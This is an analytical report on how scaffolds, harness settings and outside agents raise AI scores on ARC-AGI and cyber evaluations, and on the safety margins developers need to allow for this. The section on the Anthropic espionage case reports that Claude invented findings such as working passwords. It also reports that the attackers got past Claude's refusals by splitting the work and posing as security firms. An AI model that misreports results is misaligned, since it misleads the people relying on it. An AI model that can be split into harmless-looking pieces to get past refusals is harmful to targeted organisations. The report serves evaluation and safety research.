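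On the day of the launch, the company Symbolica AI announced a far higher score of 36%, using Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called Arcgentica, in which one agent directs four helpers. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) recalculated that result in *PRO-LONG* with the current scoring rules and got 39.0%. Their own scaffold, also called PRO-LONG, reached 42.4% with the same model.

PRO-LONG adds a log file of every board, move and result to a standard coding agent (Codex for GPT models, Claude Code for Claude). It never summarizes the log, so the log keeps its detail and can grow to more than 300,000 lines. The agent searches it by writing code. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% in plain Codex and 41.2% with the log. It scored 23.1% when it could read the log but not search it or run code, so the log helped mainly because the model could write programs to analyze it.

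Adding the log accounts for 17 points of GPT-5.5's rise from 0.43% to 41.2%, measured on identical games. The rest is the gap between its official score and its score with plain Codex, which come from different games. Outsiders can only play the 25 public games, while official scores come from 55 hidden games that ARC Prize deliberately made harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones with the same official software. If that ratio is typical, the easier games explain only a small part of GPT-5.5's gain, but the ratio could well be different for a weaker model.

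The largest claimed gain is for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% on the hidden games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% on the public games, using its own open-source scaffold, which borrows PRO-LONG's log. Strands Agents presents the difference as a measure of how much intelligence is left unused without a scaffold, but doesn't mention in that comparison that the games were different. Nobody independent has verified the 99.95% figure.

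The table below lists the cases that compare scores for the same model. The first score for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which reports that ARC Prize put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20%. A dash means the score has no comparable dollar figure.

| Benchmark and model | First score | Outside score and scaffold | Dates | Cost, first and outside | Same tasks? |
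|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 54%, Poetiq | Late 2025 | $0.81 and $31 per task | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | About 54%, Poetiq | Late 2025 | $2.20 and about $60 per task | Unverified |
| ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | 75%, Poetiq | Winter 2025–26 | $1.90 per task and – | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 39.0%, Arcgentica | March 2026 | – | No |
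| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 42.4%, PRO-LONG | March 2026; July 2026 or later | – | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 41.2%, PRO-LONG | May 2026; July 2026 or later | – | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5 | About 20% | 94.6%, PRO-LONG | Mid-2026; July 2026 or later | – and $1,500 for 25 games | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95%, Strands | July 2026; September 2026 or later | – | No |

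Only the first row combines the same model and the same hidden tasks with known costs and a result checked by a neutral party. It shows a gain of 23 points at 38 times the cost.

### Two official scores for GPT-6 Astra

Models have sometimes scored higher with their developer's own software than with a benchmark's neutral software. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on simple games, so its staff examined the model's attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the benchmark's official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

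Suppose the model works out, after long private reasoning, that a green tile opens the door only for a player who has a key, and then replies with just its next move. On the following turn, the reasoning is gone. The model has only the board and its short reply, so it has to work out the rule again.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a conversation that gets too long. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text. The gain from compaction does not necessarily conflict with the programming experiments in which compressing the history lowered scores by 4 to 5 points, because those experiments compared a summary with the full history, while here the alternative was to discard the oldest part.

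By September, ARC Prize was testing with both kinds of harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a neutral Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction. ARC Prize can't read that reasoning, which stays in a form that only OpenAI's system can use. ARC Prize used the same hidden games for both harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day.

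| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

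The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The adapter's gain over the Standard harness is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 80 points when both use low effort. The effort setting hardly matters in the adapter, where Astra does better with no reasoning than it does in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Oddly, Astra does twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts its thinking into its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

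Poetiq's gain was expensive, but every adapter run cost less than the Standard run at the same effort because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things. A tester who sees a low score and a high cost might conclude that the model can't do the tasks, when the problem is that the software makes it lose what it has already worked out.

OpenAI's own products already use both settings, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI had underestimated Astra. Outside evaluators are at greater risk of underestimating a model. A government institute or nonprofit that wants to compare several developers' models fairly has good reason to run them all through one simple interface, but that interface could produce the same falsely low score on a dangerous-capability test. OpenAI writes that this wasn't the first time it had traced a surprisingly low public score to a generic harness that dropped reasoning.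 OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm the effect.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, acknowledges that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue" but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, overlooked the difference in settings and compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

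### Tuning, leaks and selection

Scaffold builders can overfit their scaffold to the benchmark. Land tuned his system on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and tried nine ways of writing a grid as text, some of which lowered performance by about 10%. He probably didn't overfit much, because his score on the hidden puzzles was only three points lower than on the public ones. Even that gap may overstate the overfitting, because the verified run disabled tool calls, which kept his programs from being tested and corrected as they were on the public set.

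ARC-AGI-3 is more vulnerable because outsiders see only 25 games, and the hidden ones have different mechanics. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on all 25. One scaffold raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize also released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which clearly shows the weakness of a public score.

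PRO-LONG appears more general than most scaffolds. Its prompt is about 30 lines long, compared with about 600 for WorldModeler, a rival scaffold that has the model write a simulator of each game. Fox and colleagues also tested PRO-LONG on NetHack, a long, difficult dungeon game, and kept its log across five attempts. PRO-LONG helped only a little on the first attempt. After five, GPT-5.6's average best score was 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for the same agent without a log. A customer who lets an agent keep its records between jobs could see a similar rise, and a test that starts every task with an empty memory would miss it.

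Leaked answers are harder to rule out. While verifying Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model used the benchmark's color numbering correctly although nothing in the prompt mentioned ARC or colors. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. On ARC-AGI-3, Fox and colleagues concede that their results may have been helped by the fact that two of the three models they tested came out after the public games did. Familiarity also raises a model's score without a scaffold, so it doesn't necessarily widen the gap between scaffolds. But it does widen the gap between public and hidden games, which appears in most rows of the table.

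Builders also choose which results to publish. Schema's reported score of 99.0% on the public games counts the better of up to two attempts at each game, and its builders released logs only for those attempts. Arcgentica's builders published one run per game without explaining how they chose it. GPT-5.5 in PRO-LONG averages 41.2% over single runs but reaches 60.1% if only the best of five is kept. That 19-point gain is larger than the gain from PRO-LONG's log.

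A best-of-five score is reasonable for judging whether a model crosses a threshold, since an attacker can also try five times and keep what works, but it is misleading when compared with a first score from a single attempt. Selection across builders can also exaggerate gains. If 20 teams each build a scaffold that adds nothing, and luck moves each score by about 3 points either way, the best of the 20 will look 5 or 6 points better than the model alone, and that is the result people will hear about. Such luck can't explain a verified gain of 23 points, but it could easily explain many of the small gains on leaderboards.

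Land's paper is one of the few to report negative results. He found that iterative refinement and fixed reasoning templates made his system worse because the candidates became too similar, although refinement worked for Poetiq. Someone who reads only the leaderboard would see that both scaffolds succeeded and might wrongly assume that their components are interchangeable.

### Spending, and what the puzzles measure

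Poetiq's and Land's systems each cost 20 to 40 times as much per task as the model alone, and some critics would discount their gains for that reason, but spending more doesn't automatically produce such gains. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much per task as GPT-5.2 and scored 1.3 points higher. Land's system cost about two and a half times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro and scored 19 points higher. Connection failures also inflated Land's cost. OpenAI's servers rejected or dropped 84% of his requests on the public run, and the hidden run probably had similar problems.

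The cost of these gains is too low to be very reassuring. Land's run on 120 hidden puzzles cost less than $5,000, and PRO-LONG ran Fable 5 on all 25 public games for $1,500. Developers can afford the same, so gains that come from spending are the easiest for them to anticipate, provided they spend that money in testing.

The more serious limitation is that none of these puzzles involves a dangerous task. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and says it doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Its games do resemble one part of a long cyberattack, since the agent has to explore an unfamiliar system, remember what it has found and plan many steps ahead. A scaffold that helps with this in a game might also help in a network, but the resemblance is only a reason to test that, because an agent can't reset a real network the way it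 can reset a game.

ARC-AGI-2 is also unusual in providing example pairs that a scaffold can use to check its candidate answers. ARC Prize argues that current AI can reliably automate a field if the model knows the field well and the task gives a checkable signal. Outside gains like Poetiq's should therefore be larger in hacking than in biology, where checking an answer takes laboratory work.

### How long the gains lasted

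On ARC-AGI-2, newer models quickly caught up with outside agents. Poetiq's 54% with Gemini 3 Pro was a verified record on December 5, 2025. By the time Land's result appeared on February 3, GPT-5.2 alone had scored 52.9% at one-sixteenth of Poetiq's cost, and GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2% at half of it. Google's upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% nine days after Land's result appeared, but Land had submitted his system on December 15, so his lead was closer to two months. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4%.

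Google's success doesn't mean that scaffolding failed. Deep Think uses far more computation on a puzzle than the ordinary model. On one puzzle that ARC Prize examined, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and an earlier version of Deep Think used 138,000. ARC Prize interprets such long reasoning as refinement inside the model, and it expects general refinement methods to move from outside scaffolds into developers' own systems. *ARC-AGI-3* cites the precedent of prompting a model to reason step by step, which began as an outside technique and ended up in OpenAI's o1.

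The lead lasted longer on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.6 in Arcgentica scored 39% on the public games in March. Four months later, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on those games in the official software and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Only Opus 5 in July and Astra in September probably passed Arcgentica's result without an outside scaffold, and this is a guess for Opus 5, since its official score comes from the harder games. PRO-LONG's log also remained useful with stronger models, adding between 15.7 and 21 points for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, whereas one elaborate scaffold on SWE-bench Verified helped a newer Claude model less than an older one.

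Outside scaffolds therefore seem to have brought capabilities forward by between a few weeks and half a year on these benchmarks. A successor's better score soon afterwards is no reassurance when judging whether the older model is above a threshold, and the successor may even make the older model more attractive to attackers. If the developer judges the new model to be above a threshold and protects it accordingly, but keeps selling the old one with the lighter protections its original score justified, someone who wants the dangerous capability has a good reason to build a better scaffold for the old one.

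## Cyber agents built by security firms and attackers

Security firms build scaffolds for hacking, and they try new models in them quickly because a better agent brings in customers. In the best-known case, OpenAI placed GPT-5 below its High threshold for cyber in August 2025, and eight days later the security firm XBOW reported that GPT-5 had made its hacking agent much stronger. Similar disputes go back to 2024, when outsiders redid two published hacking tests on which language models had done poorly, and got far higher scores.

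### Two tests from 2024

In early 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In some tasks, the model was given the source code of a small program and had to reply with only an input that would make the program crash or misbehave, so it couldn't reason in writing or run the program. No model did well, and Meta concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defense.

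Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for software flaws at Google's Project Zero, thought this format was unrealistically difficult because human researchers work by repeatedly guessing and testing. They built a scaffold called Naptime, which gives a model up to 16 steps to explain its reasoning, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. A checker then confirms whether the attempt worked. They ran the same models on the same tasks in both set-ups. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's average scores, where 1.00 is perfect.

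| Tests | Meta's format, 1 try | Meta's format, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption, shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, where a program writes more data than it has room for, Naptime's tools raised scores far more than extra attempts did. One attempt in Naptime scored 0.71, while 20 attempts in Meta's format scored 0.20, all of it from partly correct answers. On the memory corruption tests, one attempt in Naptime scored only slightly higher than one attempt without it. The gap widened with more attempts, because scores in Meta's format stopped rising after about ten while scores in Naptime kept rising.

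Glazunov and Brand announced a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on the memory corruption tests, which overstates Naptime's effect. The 0.24 was the best score in Meta's paper, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 there. Adding a tool that detects memory errors doubled that score to 0.32 in Meta's format, with the same model and prompt. Some of the programs also had an unintended shortcut that made them easy to crash. With the shortcut removed, the like-for-like gain at 20 tries was from 0.32 to 0.55, which is still large. Glazunov and Brand published all of these figures.

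Naptime didn't help every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on the buffer overflow tests after 20 tries in Meta's format and 0.21 in Naptime, probably because it couldn't reliably operate so many tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 in Naptime, then 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. A tester who left that sentence out couldn't have known from the score that it was missing.

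Meta had underestimated the models, but its practical conclusion held up fairly well at the time. Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed to improve substantially before they would make a difference to security researchers' daily work. Every one of these tests contains a flaw, and the model is told which program it is in, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding where to look.

Six months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research did something similar in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, using InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag challenges. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, and a later agent with specialized interactive tools had solved 72 of 100. The Palisade team solved 81 of 85 with simple prompting, common hacking tools and up to five attempts per task. The studies used different models and different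 subsets of the tasks, so the jump from 29% to 95% is weak evidence about the effect of scaffolds.

Their own baseline allows a better comparison. With the benchmark's original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks when given one attempt and 43 when given ten. With the new scaffold, it solved 79 when given five attempts. The published score of 81 used a stronger model, o1-preview, to write the plan.

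The original scaffold had several easily fixed faults. It showed the model only its last five actions, cut the output of each command to 500 characters and stopped after ten actions. Agents often found the answer but ran out of turns before submitting it. The scaffold also made GPT-4o look much weaker than the older GPT-4, which solved 40 tasks in one attempt. Each improvement mattered little by itself. When Turtayev and colleagues removed them one at a time, the largest loss was eight tasks, which came from restoring the original way of reading the model's commands.

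Turtayev and colleagues also think the models' training data probably included part of the benchmark. When asked to submit answers without solving the tasks, the agent got nine right, though most of these were simple. In another task, it used a web address from a different challenge and returned that challenge's answer. Contamination would inflate the baseline too, so it probably explains only part of the gain. The tasks were also too easy to show anything about serious attacks.

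### What $36 adds

Palisade's researchers improved their agent by reading its logs and fixing what went wrong. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker without that expertise could gain by having the model improve itself. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a small model with public weights, and allowed eight hours on one H100 chip, which can be rented for that long for less than $36. On 36 InterCode-CTF tasks, the unimproved agent succeeded 58% of the time in one attempt.

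The researchers tried five methods an attacker could use to improve the agent: giving it more attempts, giving it more steps per attempt, having the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure, having it redesign its own workflow, and fine-tuning it on its own successful runs. Rewriting the prompt worked best within the budget, raising the success rate by more than 40%, from about 21 tasks to at least 29. It also did better than the same number of plain retries, and it needs only one extra call to the model each time.

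The 40% figure compares one attempt with several, so part of it comes from trying again. OpenAI's main cyber score for GPT-5 already allowed twelve attempts, and better prompts would add less to that score than to a single-attempt score. The fine-tuning gain took only 33 successful runs to produce, but only outsiders who can fine-tune the model can get it.

The gains also depend on whether the attacker can start again. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker gets only one chance at a target that reacts to failed attempts, as a live company's systems may. In that case only preparation helps, and it used more of the small budget and gained less.

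Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and publish evidence that it has. This is a good rule and easy to follow. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports its main cyber results at twelve attempts without showing whether the scores had leveled off.

### GPT-5 in XBOW's agent

OpenAI's tests had shown little progress from o3 to GPT-5. De Moor and Ziegler reported on August 15, 2025, that GPT-5 raised the pass rate of XBOW's agent on an internal benchmark from 55% to 79%. XBOW then repeated a demonstration it had given the week before at the Black Hat security conference, in which its agent attacked live websites listed on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. With GPT-5, the agent compromised nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

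The GPT-5 agent also worked faster, building a working attack in a median of 17 rounds instead of 24. For one type of flaw, 18% of the older agent's reports were false, while the GPT-5 agent made no false reports and found almost twice as many flaws. In a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the flaws that the older agent had found, and the older agent found only 23% of those that the GPT-5 agent had found. If both percentages describe the same pair of runs, the GPT-5 agent found about three times as many flaws.

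XBOW compared two sets of models in the same scaffold by replacing its older agent's "alloy", a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, with GPT-5. The table shows this comparison alongside OpenAI's tests.

| Model | OpenAI's test scaffold, OpenAI's tasks | XBOW's agent, XBOW's internal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About level with GPT-5 | No figure published |
| Sonnet and Gemini alloy | Not tested | 55% |
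| GPT-5 | About level with o3 | 79% |

The 24-point gain is the difference between GPT-5 and the alloy, so it doesn't measure how much capability OpenAI missed, although the headline about "hidden hacking power" suggests that it does. Measuring the elicitation gap would require running GPT-5 in both scaffolds on the same tasks, and neither company has published such a test. The case does show that progress between models looked larger in XBOW's scaffold than in OpenAI's.

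Even that comparison is inexact, because the two companies started from different models. De Moor and Ziegler write that they "didn't get much joy out of o3", so XBOW's gain over o3 might have been larger. The tasks also differ. XBOW looks for flaws in web applications, while OpenAI used competition puzzles and emulated networks. GPT-5 may simply have improved more at XBOW's kind of work.

A scaffold can hide progress as well as reveal it. The first reasoning models did worse in XBOW's agent than ordinary models because they tried to work out the answer before looking at the target. De Moor and Ziegler once watched DeepSeek R1 think for many minutes without sending the website a request, then produce an elaborate attack on pages that didn't exist. A firm judging AI progress by its own agent at that point would have concluded that reasoning made models worse at hacking.

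XBOW sells automated security tests, so it benefits from reports that its platform makes models much stronger. The title of its announcement says that performance doubled, and the opening claims gains of more than a factor of two. But 55% to 79% is a rise of 44%, and the live result was "nearly twice". XBOW hasn't released the tasks in its internal benchmark, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error. XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's global leaderboard, which is some outside evidence that its agent works, but not evidence about how the models compare.

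OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since a High rating would have required it to add safeguards before release. It commissioned an outside test from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, which agreed that GPT-5 was of limited use to attackers. But Irregular found more progress than OpenAI had. According to OpenAI's card, GPT-5 solved several of Irregular's challenges that o3 had failed, including a simulated attack across a network of four machines, and made progress on some that it didn't finish. Its average success rates were 51% on avoiding detection, 49% on network attacks and 35% on finding and exploiting flaws.

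Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* explains why the firm still didn't consider the model a dependable tool for attackers. GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach but failed to follow it, either because it judged the approach unlikely to work or because it turned to simpler ideas that failed. XBOW's scaffold might correct some of this, since its coordinator can send other agents to try different approaches on the same target, and one of them may follow the path that the first abandoned. Running XBOW's agent on Irregular's challenges would show whether this is enough to solve any of the four hard ones, and would provide the missing comparison between scaffolds.

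### The wording of the High threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way to do so is to carry out whole attacks, from beginning to end and without human help, on targets with reasonable defenses. Another is to find and exploit "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities automatically.

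XBOW's results provide almost no evidence about end-to-end attacks, in which an intruder moves through a network, stays there and steals data. Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, acknowledges that XBOW works within agreed limits and doesn't carry out such attacks. But he argues that the gap is narrowing, and cites one case in which XBOW's agent completed a chain of 48 steps without human help.

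The results are much closer to the wording about vulnerabilities. XBOW's agent finds flaws in companies' live websites and proves that they are exploitable, and people only review the reports before submission. OpenAI doesn't define "operationally relevant". If a confirmed flaw in a working commercial website counts, GPT-5 in XBOW's agent did what the threshold describes. If the phrase covers only flaws that would help cause the harm OpenAI is worried about, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, most website flaws probably wouldn't count. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 didn't enable people to discover and exploit operationally relevant vulnerabilities, so the two firms either had different flaws in mind or got different results from the model.

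XBOW's older agent was already finding and exploiting flaws in live sites, at about half the rate. On the broad reading, models from Anthropic and Google had therefore met this part of the threshold before GPT-5 came out. That would hardly excuse OpenAI, because when it decides which risks to track, it asks what people could do without frontier AI, and it gives the tools of 2021 as an example of that baseline. What a rival's model makes possible therefore doesn't count as existing capability.

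A scaffold's contribution seems to count toward the High threshold, because OpenAI promises in the same framework to test with the best scaffolds available, which would make little sense otherwise. One could still object that XBOW's platform removed the bottleneck and the model didn't, since OpenAI uses the term "the model" in the High threshold and "tool-augmented model" in the Critical threshold. XBOW was publicly demonstrating its agent in the same week that OpenAI published the GPT-5 card, but OpenAI doesn't mention in the card that it tested the model in any commercial hacking agent.

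XBOW's evidence weakens OpenAI's finding on automated discovery and exploitation, because OpenAI's tests left out the kind of scaffold most likely to show that capability. The evidence doesn't prove that GPT-5 belonged above the threshold, however. The finding on end-to-end operations is better supported, since Pattern Labs and OpenAI agreed on it and XBOW has published nothing that contradicts it.

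### XBOW's tests in 2026

XBOW has continued to test new models and now discloses more about its method. Ziegler (2026) explains in *GPT-5.5* that the benchmark consists of open-source applications with known vulnerabilities, each frozen at the version that contains the flaw. XBOW's main measure is the miss rate, the share of these flaws that the agent fails to find. The agent missed 40% with GPT-5, 18% with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 10% with GPT-5.5.

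GPT-5's miss rate had been 21% in August 2025, if the 79% pass rate from that month is comparable. XBOW may have made the benchmark harder or changed the conditions, but Ziegler doesn't explain the difference. The comparison among the three models in April 2026 is probably sound, since XBOW presumably ran them under the same conditions. But comparing XBOW's announcements to measure progress over time would give a misleading result.

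Six weeks later, Ford (2026) announced in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that GPT-5.5 was now part of XBOW's product, and presented the same figures as a 75% cut in missed vulnerabilities compared with GPT-5 and a 44% cut compared with Opus 4.6. He argues that GPT-5.5 supplies the intelligence and XBOW supplies everything needed to use it, such as memory, coordination and checking results. This may well be true, but XBOW would have to publish GPT-5.5's score without XBOW's platform to show how much the platform adds.

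XBOW came closer to such a test with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released to only about 40 organizations. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, describes a team of ten experts who used the model both in Claude Code and in XBOW's own agents. He distinguishes the two setups because tools, prompting and access to the live site "materially affect outcomes". However, he doesn't report scores for the same tasks in both scaffolds, a comparison XBOW was unusually well placed to make.

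In XBOW's agent, with a limit of 80 actions per case, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 missed 18%, as in the April test, Mythos Preview would have missed about 10%, the same as GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports a similar result from AISI, which sells no hacking agent. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated corporate attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, which is no real difference with so few runs. GPT-5.5 did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. The two testers used different scaffolds and tasks but both found the models roughly equal, whereas earlier tests of GPT-5 had disagreed about how far it had advanced.

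Giving the agent more access made a large difference. Ziegler compared the same models with and without the application's source code, and with and without access to the running website. Taking away the website lowered scores more than taking away the code, even though the agent could in principle find every flaw in this benchmark from the code alone. Other models lost more than Mythos Preview did. When Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both had the code, the gap between them widened, and Mythos Preview missed 55% fewer flaws. A developer would therefore get different answers about how dangerous its model is, and how much it has improved on its predecessor, depending on whether it tested on source code alone or on a live system alone.

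At AISI, the size of an improvement also depended on the kind of test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges but significant improvement on multi-step attacks. GPT-5's rating had rested partly on capture-the-flag challenges, and few of OpenAI's tests at the time were long enough to show a gain on multi-step attacks.

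XBOW's other tests show that a model can do worse with prompts written for another model. XBOW asks models to judge whether a script is safe to run on a customer's site. Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model, got 90.1% right, Opus 4.6 got 81.2% and Mythos Preview got 77.8%. XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku, so Ziegler considers Opus the fairer comparison for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview often followed the rules literally where Opus followed their intention, and clearer instructions might fix this.

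Ziegler also found that Mythos Preview wasn't the best value. Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and an agent running a cheaper model such as GPT-5.5 for longer often found as much for less money. Developers judge each model separately against a threshold, but an attacker with a fixed budget can choose among all the models on sale. The attacker may therefore do more damage per dollar with a weaker model, especially when the developer restricts access to the strongest one and leaves a cheaper one open to everyone.

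### A framework that attackers built around Claude Code

Unlike security firms, attackers don't want publicity for their agents, so evidence about their scaffolds usually comes from whoever catches them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed account of such a scaffold. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and identifies as Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, banned the group's accounts over the following ten days and notified the affected organizations.

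The attackers used Claude Code as one part of a larger scaffold, which divided an attack into small jobs, gave these to several copies of Claude, and recorded progress so that work could resume days later. Claude used mostly open-source security tools. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved each major step. In one phase, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

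The scaffold also helped the attackers get around Claude's refusals. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and each small job looked harmless without the rest of the attack. Developers who test capability with a version that doesn't refuse already account for this. But a developer that relies on refusals to protect a model it has judged below a threshold may have less protection than it thinks, because dividing the work into small jobs hides an agent's purpose as well as making it more effective.

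There are several reasons to treat the account with caution. Only Anthropic has the logs, and its report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other investigators could check. Anthropic bases the 80% to 90% figure partly on the speed and volume of requests, which show that software did most of the activity but not that it did the hardest part. Choosing a target and deciding when to proceed may take little time but a lot of experience. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders and uses the report to urge security teams to adopt AI, though it had little to gain by publicizing its own model's role in espionage.

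During the operation, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. XBOW's validators guard against such errors, but results are easier to check when the aim is to prove that one flaw exists than when it is to steal useful intelligence from an unfamiliar network. Anthropic calls the false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Ziegler quotes it, describes a case in which AI automated 80% to 90% of an intrusion, but concludes that fully autonomous end-to-end attacks "have not been reported".

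Anthropic's evidence is not enough to support its warning that less experienced groups can now potentially run attacks like this. The one group it describes was well resourced and professionally organized, and its members knew how to run an intrusion before they had Claude. The case also doesn't measure an elicitation gap, because nobody knows how the same operators would have performed with plain Claude Code.

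Anthropic's account does show that capable attackers build their own scaffolds and use them against real targets. Anthropic writes that the custom work went into connecting existing tools, and that the group relied little on its own tools or on advanced new attack methods. A testing team with a few experienced security engineers could probably build something comparable before a model's release, if it assumed that attackers would run many copies of a commercial agent at once and give each copy only a harmless-looking piece of the job.

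## Allowing for scaffolds that do not exist yet

A testing team can copy the scaffolds that attackers and security firms use today, but not the ones they will build next year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a developer may release a model widely and then learn from someone's new technique that its safeguards were insufficient. More testing doesn't remove this risk, because there is always another way to improve a model's performance. The paper considers asking developers to put in more and better effort than an attacker probably would, but says this is probably too conservative and leaves open how much effort is enough. Developers therefore need to allow for later improvements when they stop testing.

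### Safety margins

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggest that developers use a safety margin, adding protections at a lower score than the one they consider dangerous. They give Anthropic's first policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and it reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks.

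That rule allows for some later improvement in scaffolds. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, a customer with a reliable checker has a 52% chance of at least one success in seven independent attempts. But the rule counts a task as failed if the model completes it 2% of the time, even though the same customer would have about an even chance of completing it in 35 attempts. The rule also misses any task that the model cannot complete until someone supplies a missing tool.

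In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic still promised "headroom" but gave no number. It said headroom was needed because someone might modify the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steal it, in the months after testing. It didn't mention customers' scaffolds there, although the policy's main test covered all widely accessible improvements. Anthropic had earlier said that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict "the precise buffer" it needed, according to a passage quoted in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026).

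A margin also needs a threshold precise enough to measure from, or outsiders can't check it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The grades cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and some companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

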